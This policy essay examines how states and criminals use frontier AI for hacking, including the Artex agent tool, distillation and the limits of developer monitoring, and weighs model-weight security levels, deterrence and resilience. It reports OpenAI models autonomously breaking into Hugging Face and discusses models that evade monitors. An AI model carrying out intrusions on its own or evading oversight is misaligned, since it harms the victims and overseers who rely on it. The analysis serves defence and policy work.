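These cases come from an American company that bars users in China, Russia and Iran, so they are weak evidence of how the United States and its allies use AI for hacking. Those governments can get models by contract, and Anthropic has made versions of Claude for American national security agencies to use in classified work. Quartz also mentioned pro-Ukrainian hackers who used AI to break into Russian defence contractors.

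### Artex and the attacks on US agencies

The most prominent attacks in late 2026 involved Artex, a tool that doesn't depend on any particular AI developer. It uses AI agents to automate steps in a break-in that once needed a person. A Chinese engineer released it in July as a tool for testing defences, and hackers adapted it. Artex relies entirely on outside models, according to Constantin (2026), in *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*.

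On 4 December the *New York Times* reported that American officials thought hackers tied to China were most likely behind several Artex attacks on government networks, including systems that the CIA and the FBI use. Officials were more confident than in November, but Constantin noted that the importance of the breaches was still unclear. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) added that China's embassy had not immediately responded, and that Beijing generally denies such accusations.

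The FBI has been more cautious in its public warnings. In *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a notice of 5 December, it dated AI-enabled campaigns against government and law enforcement to at least October. Skinner (2026) pointed out in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* that the bureau did not say which agencies the attackers had targeted or who was responsible.

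Both states and criminals use Artex. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) lists six groups, including Salt Typhoon, which American officials blame for breaking into telephone companies in 2024. Greig's *Microsoft: China's Salt Typhoon hackers are using Artex* (2026) reported that state-backed groups from China and North Korea had adopted the tool. Its author took the code down in October, but others had already copied it, and at least one Chinese company now sells access to a version.

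Security companies and government agencies, rather than AI developers, made most of the public discoveries. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a China-linked group that ran Artex with DeepSeek and another commercial model. CrowdStrike saw the attacks begin on 17 October and published its findings 12 days later. According to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026), part of the evidence came from a computer on which the attackers had left their files exposed. A more careful group might have stayed hidden for longer. Bot Mutiny also noted that CrowdStrike cited no confirmation from a government or victim.

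The FBI took longer, issuing its first detailed alert in mid-November, about three months after attackers began using Artex. ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) quotes the bureau's finding that some attackers obtained privileged access in under three hours. At that speed, a ten-day investigation is too late to help the current victim, though it can help later ones.

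So far, the number of targets has been a poor measure of how much damage AI attacks do. The group CrowdStrike reported on targeted more than 200 organisations, but The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026) reported confirmed activity after a break-in at only nine of them. Some of those break-ins were serious, as the group got deep into two Latin American foreign ministries. An article in Lawfare argues that AI has clearly made hacking more efficient, but that there is little evidence it has made operations more effective.

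Microsoft found that Artex makes no effort to hide by default, and that defenders can recognise it by its bursts of very fast activity. Constantin quoted Joe Lin, who runs an American company that develops offensive cyber tools, as saying that Artex's users were "trading off on stealth". A state that wants to remain inside a network for years would therefore have good reason to keep using skilled people for its most valuable targets.

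### Identity checks when the attacker issues the documents

Developers increasingly want to know who is using their most capable models. Since 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued document before using some of its advanced models through its API. Anthropic can demand verification when it sees signs of abuse, and it bans accounts that fail. It gave access to Mythos 5, its strongest model at hacking, only to organisations it had invited.

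Identity checks rely on the assumption that a convincing false identity is expensive. That is reasonable for a fraudster, who has to buy or steal documents and may need new ones after a ban, but a government can print its own. The issuing country digitally signs the data on a modern passport's chip. A company can use this signature to confirm that the government issued the passport, but not that the name in it is the carrier's real name.

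States have long used false identity documents for more dangerous work than opening an account. British police said the two Russians accused of the 2018 Salisbury poisoning had travelled on genuine Russian passports in false names, though Russia denied involvement. In 2010 Britain expelled an Israeli diplomat after concluding that Israel had copied British passports, which the killers of a Hamas official in Dubai then used. American undercover officers also carry official documents in false names.

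A state may be able to pass identity checks without a false name by asking an employee of a real security company to apply for access, since that person's documents, work history and references will all be genuine. North Korea's remote workers got through employers' ordinary checks even with stolen identities.

How much identity checks help depends largely on how many accounts an attacker needs. If every account had to belong to a different living person, Alibaba would have needed more than 3,500 people at the peak of its campaign. A state could find that many, but organising them would be slow and hard to keep secret. A hacking team might need only a handful of accounts. Strict checks are therefore much better at limiting distillation than at keeping a few intelligence officers away from a model.

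A patient user may never trigger checks that start only after something looks suspicious. Anthropic argues that developers should offer their models' most advanced biological abilities only to users whose institutions they have verified, since a classifier can't reliably tell what an expert intends. The same reasoning applies to hacking, where defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions.

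A developer can look for evidence outside any single government's control, such as published work, a meeting in person or a recommendation from a customer it already trusts. It can also keep checking how people use the model after approving them. This vetting takes staff time, so it suits a programme with hundreds of members better than a service with millions. It would also favour large Western companies over independent researchers and over hospitals or ministries in poorer countries, which need defensive tools too. An attacker could still recruit someone who already has access.

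Rules based on location have a similar drawback. Anthropic's rules bar an honest scientist in Tehran from using Claude, but an intelligence officer with a passport from a third country might be able to use it.

### Models that no outside developer can watch

A developer can monitor only the models it runs, so a state can avoid monitoring by running an open-weight model on its own computers. A state can also use a domestic company's service. The company keeps records, but the government can control who sees them.

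Anthropic found that a consultant in Bamako, who it believes worked with Mali's intelligence service, had used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran on local models, so the account ban did not affect it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Earlier, IANS's *Threat Actor Uses DeepSeek to Launch Autonomous Cyberattack Campaign* (2026) described a Chinese-speaking attacker who used DeepSeek against 460 targets with little human help but compromised only three systems. IANS did not report any link to a state.

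Failing to stop companies from distilling Claude, which means training their own models on its answers, can also weaken the safeguards against states. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to the distilled models, and several of the companies that Anthropic and the American agencies accuse of distillation publish their model weights. If distillation works as well as Anthropic believes, a state can download those weights and get some of Claude's ability without Anthropic's monitoring.

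One argument for monitoring despite this limit is that the best open-weight models, which blocked users could turn to, still trail the best closed ones at hacking by a few months. Anthropic found no misuse of its Fable or Mythos models in the cases it reported, apart from one distillation campaign. A Russian-speaking criminal tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model and failed. These results are encouraging, but Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects.

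States also keep using services that others can monitor. The Russian operator used Claude when good open-weight models were free to download, and the group CrowdStrike described combined DeepSeek with another commercial model. Convenience probably explains some of this. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) describes four groups with no stated link to any government that relied mostly on Claude, although they also had DeepSeek's open-weight models.

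Monitoring gives useful warning as long as states keep using commercial models. Anthropic examined 30 days of activity by institutions of states it considers adversaries and found about 35 separate biological research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have helped a weapons programme. Anthropic argues that developers can now see threats that even governments can't. Monitoring probably misses more of the work of a state's most secretive units, which are less likely to use a commercial chatbot than students, contractors and hurried officials are.

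A developer that finds a state group using its model also has to decide how quickly to ban it. A quick ban protects the next victim but stops the developer from observing the group. Watching for longer could reveal more targets and accounts, but it lets the group use the model in further attacks. Anthropic investigated the 2025 case for about ten days and banned accounts throughout.

Monitoring can also drive away the states being monitored. DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly passed their customers' requests to Claude, which gave its American developer, Anthropic, working passwords for a Russian government database and surveillance data from a user probably linked to the Chinese army. Any government that learns of this has good reason to move sensitive work to computers it controls, as does a European or Indian ministry that doesn't want an American company to read its requests.

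## The case for and against building safeguards to stop states

AI companies design most of their safeguards for criminals. People who want them to plan for states as well usually rely on four claims:

1. States will make leading AI models a top target.
2. Present safeguards would not stop them.
3. The loss would be grave enough to justify great expense.
4. Better protection is feasible at a bearable cost.

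The argument needs all four premises. If states don't want the models much, or a stolen model soon loses its value, a company can reasonably spend its money on something else. Someone could also accept that states want the models and would do great harm with them, but think that nothing a company could build would keep those states out.

### Whether states will make leading models a top target

States have put great effort into stealing technology before. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (Ladish, 2024) describes how Chinese hackers took designs for the American F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone had cost more than $50 billion, by breaking into the less secure of the many companies involved. China has denied stealing the designs. In 2014 the *New York Times* reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had broken into the servers of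 the Chinese technology company Huawei.

Governments now treat the best models as a security matter. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the head of China's Ministry of State Security, named Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using them against China. But an intelligence service that fears a foreign model has good reason to want a copy, if only to learn what the model could do to its own country's systems. ABC News (2026) reports in *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* that unreleased models from the two companies have since found weaknesses in some of the mathematics behind online encryption. Any agency that reads other countries' messages would want such a model.

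The main evidence against this claim is that, as of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed that a state stole a leading model's weights. The two leaks that RAND counted in 2024 involved a Meta model and a Mistral model. Both seem to have come from people with legitimate access, and nobody has publicly linked either to a government. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) summarises the September advisory by American agencies, which concerned distillation. If Chinese companies already had Claude's weights, they would have had little reason to collect millions of its answers.

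That is fair evidence about the companies, but weaker evidence about intelligence services, which might keep a stolen model to themselves. In 2024 two founders of Gladstone AI, a firm that had advised the US State Department, described a security official at a leading lab who wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the lab's work, according to The Washington Times (2024). But a state that had stolen a model for espionage would be unlikely to reveal the theft by releasing a copy.

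The silence is strong evidence only if such thefts usually become public. Suppose someone thinks there is an even chance that a state has already stolen a leading model. If there was a 90 per cent chance that the public would have learned of a theft, the silence should lower that estimate to 9 per cent. If the chance was only 20 per cent, the estimate should fall only to 44 per cent. The second case is probably closer to the truth. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, and the public learned of it more than a year later, from the *New York Times*. The company believed the hacker was a private individual, and a state would have tried harder to stay hidden.

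The public record therefore supports the claim that states want these models, but can't show how high the models rank among their targets.

### Whether present safeguards would stop them

Anthropic conceded in August 2026 that no leading developer, including itself, could withstand the most capable attackers. Faisal reported that Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who has studied OpenAI's and Anthropic's practices, told the *Financial Times* in December that the two companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3".

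Some caution about the December reviews is reasonable. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's account. Anthropic said that RAND had made the assessments from outside, and RAND also wrote the scale. Nevo, who calls for a national programme to reach the scale's top level in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, led the RAND study that defined that level. Much of the case for stronger security therefore comes from one institution. But Anthropic's admission doesn't depend on RAND, and neither does the public record of breaches at the NSA, the CIA and other organisations with far more experience of defending secrets.

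A better objection is that a safeguard can be useful even if it can't withstand a state's best operation. Ladish gives the example of a company ranked 400th on China's list of targets, for which SL4 might be enough. This should reassure a small developer with an ordinary model, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are unlikely to rank that low.

### Whether the loss would be grave enough

Stolen models lose value quickly. In June 2026, Nickel and Miller wrote in *'It's a hurricane warning'* that the United States had at most six to 12 months before Beijing could compete with models such as Mythos. In British government tests of hacking ability, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months. A state that stole a model on the day of its release might therefore gain about half a year over a state that waited.

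A six-month lead can still matter a great deal. An intelligence service could use the model to find software flaws, break into foreign networks and leave hidden ways back in that would remain useful after the model was out of date. The lead would matter even more if the model could automate AI research. If it made research three times as fast, six months with it would bring as much progress as 18 months without it.

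The comparison with open-weight models also understates what a thief could get. The British tests used released models, while a thief inside a developer's network could take an unreleased one. A single stolen model would become outdated, but a thief who stayed in the network could take each new model as it appeared, and the developer would lose its whole lead.

The harm also depends on who steals the model. A powerful government doesn't want terrorists to have a dangerous model either, so it would probably guard its stolen copy. On this view, theft by a leading intelligence service is less dangerous than a public leak, and a company benefits from each attacker it can stop, even if it can't stop the most capable ones.

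Ladish is less optimistic about the thief's caution, because a state under enough pressure to steal a model is unlikely to follow its developer's safety plans. The thief could also remove the model's safety training, as Ladish's research group did with Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. States also lose control of what they hold. In 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA. Within weeks, the WannaCry attack had used one of them to infect more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea, which denied it.

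People outside the developer's country may weigh the loss differently. If China stole an American model and used it only to catch up, the United States would lose an advantage, but a Brazilian or an Indian might see little harm. The case for safeguards against states persuades more people when it concerns weapons, sabotage or an AI system that nobody controls.

### Whether better protection is feasible

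RAND's experts disagreed most about what it would take to stop a state. Their views ranged from the belief that SL3 is enough against every attacker to the belief that no system will ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation. A company would budget differently depending on which view it accepted.

| If this view is right | What a company should do |
|---|---|
| SL3 stops every attacker | Finish SL3 and spend little beyond it |
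| SL5 stops most top-priority operations | Build SL5 if the model is dangerous enough |
| Nothing seriously hinders those operations | Protect against lesser attacks, and don't build a model whose theft would be catastrophic |

The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking. They disagreed much more about physical access, suppliers, spies and side-channel attacks, which extract information from signals such as a machine's power use. Much of the evidence on these subjects is secret, so outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

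Many organisations that spent heavily on security have still suffered severe breaches, which is some reason to doubt that SL3 is enough. But defences do seem to make a difference to states. Ladish argues that software has become much more secure since 2000, so even advanced states must now spend millions of dollars on new flaws and choose their targets carefully.

Estimates of the cost and time required are rough. Ladish guessed in 2024 that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and cited a RAND suggestion that the research might take as long as five years. Nevo wants the US government to pay for much of the work, over two to three years. The plan would begin with small sites that only run finished models, then expand to full-scale data centres costing tens of billions of dollars. That is large but not unusual for the industry, since Nvidia's Jensen Huang has put the cost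 of an ordinary one-gigawatt AI data centre at $50 billion to $60 billion.

A $30 billion programme that reduced the chance of a theft from 50 to 20 per cent would pay for itself if the theft would do more than $100 billion of harm ($30 billion ÷ 0.3). A government that fears a pandemic or sabotage of its power grid could easily estimate the harm above that figure, but a company that counts only the cost of training a replacement model never would.

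This difference is one of Nevo's two reasons for thinking the market won't provide enough security. If a foreign state hid a backdoor in a model for use in a future war, the developer's profits wouldn't suffer in peacetime. The other is competition, since a company that invests heavily in security falls behind rivals that don't.

The programme would develop secure chips, checked software, vetting methods and buildings that the country could use quickly if a model became important enough. Nevo does not ask companies to adopt SL5 now, so most of the burden on everyday research would come only when these protections came into use. This is a sensible answer to uncertainty about how dangerous models will become, but it depends on somebody recognising in time that a model needs the protection. A company in a close race will be tempted to say that its model doesn't need it yet, and no later upgrade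 can recover weights that a state has already copied.

*Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests a less ambitious minimum, which would require developers to withstand an OC4 operation. The US government would give them technical and financial support, and the rule would also cover models that companies use only internally. Developers would not have to withstand the few top-priority operations that the experts disagree about most.

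### What strict security would cost research

Rosen said that better protection would require companies to isolate their systems, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict employees' access, according to Mehta. These measures could slow the development of AI models.

Safeguards against states could slow safety research even more. Much of this research involves testing the most capable model available, for instance to see whether it evades a monitor or how it responds to a new kind of training. Researchers need broad access for these tests, but security depends on giving as few people as possible access to the weights. Those who study a model's internal activity may also need to export large amounts of data, which a cap on outgoing data prevents.

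Waiting for approval may be the largest drawback. If each one-day experiment needs two days of approval first, a researcher who has to see one result before planning the next experiment can run about seven a month instead of 21. Strict separation between teams would also leave that researcher with fewer colleagues to ask for advice and fewer results from other teams to build on.

Companies could reduce these burdens by giving safety researchers priority for approvals. They could also do early work on smaller or older models and run only the final experiments inside the protected network, but that wouldn't help with dangers that appear only in the most capable models, which most need protection.

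Some people would welcome slower progress because it would give safety research and government more time. But if one careful company slows down and its rivals don't, the rivals will take the lead. Security is also part of making AI safe, because an attacker who can alter a developer's monitoring system could make a dangerous model look harmless. Altering that system may be easier than stealing terabytes of weights.

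### Deterrence by threatened retaliation

Governments could also try to deter states from attacking instead of trying to keep them out. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expect that if one state came close to a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, first by hacking and, as a last resort, by attacking data centres. Since every state would know this, none would gain by racing ahead. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

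Their plan separately calls for strong protection of model weights against terrorists and other rogue actors. But the deterrence works only if rivals can see inside and reach each other's projects, and a perfect SL5 data centre would prevent both. Someone who relies on this deterrence therefore has a reason not to want complete protection against states.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would be as stable as nuclear deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued in 2025 that states can't easily tell how close a rival is to a dangerous lead, that there is no clear line for when to act, and that sabotage might only delay the project. A dangerous training run is harder to recognise than a nuclear attack because it looks much like any other training run from outside. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied later that year that deterrence can work without perfect information or a perfectly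 clear line. That is true of deterrence in general, but a mistaken attack on a data centre could start a war.

Threats to punish theft have a mixed record. In 2015, after the United States threatened sanctions, China agreed not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security firm FireEye then found far fewer break-ins by Chinese groups, although the decline had begun a year before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

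Espionage for national security is even harder to deter because almost every capable state practises it. In 2015 the US government discovered that hackers had taken about 22 million records from the agency that handles security clearances. James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, called China the leading suspect, but added, "You have to kind of salute the Chinese for what they did." He also said the United States would have done the same. China denied involvement. An American threat to punish the theft of model weights would be more credible if American agencies were willing to leave Chinese models alone.

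### Resilience and delay

*Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by Toner, argues that governments should spend more effort preparing for dangerous abilities to spread. The best model is extremely expensive to train, but the cost of matching its abilities falls quickly. Within a couple of years, a task that once needed a huge computing cluster may run on a powerful home computer. A government that tried to keep such an ability from everyone forever would have to watch a growing number of people and would become less likely to succeed.

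Toner calls the time between a model's first appearance and the spread of equally capable ones an "adaptation buffer". Defenders can use it to repair important software, stockpile protective equipment, prepare vaccines or plan how to recover from a large attack. In August 2026 an open letter from OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other signatories also warned of a "limited window" for defence, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026). The letter asked organisations to make cyber defence an immediate priority and to fix weaknesses in their own software, as Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reported.

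Resilience works against every attacker, including one that trained its own model rather than stealing one. It is less useful against a state that steals a model to speed up its own AI research, since vaccines and software updates don't prevent that. Toner limits the argument to misuse by groups such as terrorists and excludes the race between countries. Toner also supports modest efforts to slow the spread of dangerous models and warns that the buffer may be too short if AI advances very fast.

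Delay and resilience therefore complement each other. A company's task is much easier if it aims only to keep a model's weights safe until models of similar ability are freely available, and it can succeed without catching a thief. A cap of ten kilobytes a second would make the thief wait more than seven months for a usable copy of a two-terabyte model. If the gap found in the British hacking tests held, anyone could by then download a model that was about as good at hacking.

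The goal of delay suits hacking and weapons knowledge better than automated research, where a few months might decide who leads. Delay also achieves little if nobody uses the time, as when a hospital leaves its software unrepaired for seven months.

### The price of government help

Even if society should pay to keep states out, AI companies may be the wrong ones to do it. There is a precedent in American nuclear power plants, whose owners must guard against armed attackers but, since 1967, have not been required by federal rules to protect against attacks by an enemy of the United States, including a foreign government. The military is responsible for that. AI companies could ask for the same division of labour, but a covert theft inside a private company's network is harder to detect than an approaching bomber, and a government can't see it without access to that network.

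*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and compares four ways of applying their lessons to AI.

| Approach | Security achieved | Burden on companies |
|---|---|---|
| A law that binds every developer of high-risk models | High, with the best prospect of stopping states | High |
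| A condition for selling AI to the federal government | Medium | Medium |
| Certification by an industry body | Medium to low | Low |
| Voluntary cooperation with government | Low | Low |

These ratings are judgements, since nobody has tried the first three on AI developers. Mitch and colleagues also warn that very strict rules could keep small companies out of the market. Anne Neuberger, a former White House official who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, said the labs "should frankly be required to do a lot more", according to Mehta.

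Government help would also bring secrecy. Rosen wants companies to receive classified assessments of the threats they face. Most of their staff could not see these. US security clearances normally go only to citizens, and many leading AI researchers come from other countries. Outsiders would find it harder to judge whether a company's security was adequate, or whether officials were exaggerating a threat to justify more control.

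Concentrating power in the government may be the greater drawback. Under Nevo's plan, the government would own the most secure data centres, and the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems four times a year to test them. No commercial tester could imitate a hostile state as well. But the agencies would learn how to break into every leading American developer, and the government would control the buildings that held the most capable models.

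The government already has some say over who may use new AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic restricted new models to customers approved by the Trump administration during a cybersecurity review, and OpenAI said it did so at the administration's request, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*. An administration that can choose a model's users and also guards its weights could favour its allies or deny the model to its critics.

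A country could limit these dangers by having an independent regulator carry out inspections instead of the intelligence services, and by letting companies challenge orders in court. Mitch and colleagues' proposals include protecting whistleblowers and publicly naming companies that break the rules. These measures restrain a government that respects its own laws, but they would do little in a country where courts can't overrule the security services. Safeguards strong enough to stop other states would mainly strengthen the government there.

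### When AI gives criminals a state's abilities

The debate assumes that states can do things criminals can't, but AI is weakening that assumption, at least for hacking. Anthropic's September 2026 report described two undergraduates in a group that used Claude to find zero-days in a major security product. *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) reports the company's broader conclusion. In July, OpenAI's models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, without a person directing them. OpenAI expects such attacks to become more common (Rowe, 2026, *OpenAI models autonomously hacked into different AI company*).

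In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute found that models completed about half of its apprentice-level hacking tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The length of the tasks they could finish alone was doubling roughly every eight months.

If AI cut the price of a zero-day flaw from $500,000 to $5,000, a criminal syndicate with a budget of $1 million, the maximum RAND assumes for such groups, could buy 200 instead of two. RAND treated access to zero-days at scale as something that separated states from everyone else, so its definition of a criminal syndicate may soon be out of date.

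Defenders can use the same models, and sometimes get them first. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave Mythos to a small group of large companies, including Amazon, Apple, Cisco, JPMorgan Chase and Nvidia, so they could find flaws before hackers did. *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI* (Miller, 2026) reports that a small group of unauthorised users got access anyway.

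The figures so far are less alarming than the warnings. Martin wrote in September that reports of software flaws had reached record levels since June, but that nobody had yet observed a proportionate rise in attacks. Defenders may be finding many of the flaws first. Attackers may also need time to exploit the flaws they find, so attacks could still rise.

Ross Anderson's example of Paddy and Brian suggests that defenders would gain a lasting advantage if AI could find and repair most of the flaws in their software. Paddy, the attacker, needs only one flaw, and Brian, the defender, fails because human testers find only a small share of them. If AI let Brian find and repair 95 per cent of the flaws in a program, the one Paddy found would have only a 5 per cent chance of surviving, and any others he found would probably be gone too. This depends on repairs reaching the machines that need them,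 and Nevo notes that defenders usually adopt new tools more slowly than attackers because they have to test and approve them first.

Leading AI developers are better placed than most defenders because they get the strongest models first and can repair their own systems quickly. Hospitals and small companies will benefit later. A state's advantage over a criminal in attacking an AI developer may therefore come to depend less on secret software flaws. The state will still be able to give orders to suppliers, support a recruit for years and protect its hackers from prosecution, and a criminal can't gain those abilities from a better model.

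Criminals may soon be able to break ordinary software as states do now, which strengthens the case for some of the measures RAND reserved for states. A developer that worries only about criminals will increasingly need hardware limits on outgoing data and simple, thoroughly checked connections. It would still have much less need to prepare for a supplier acting under government orders.
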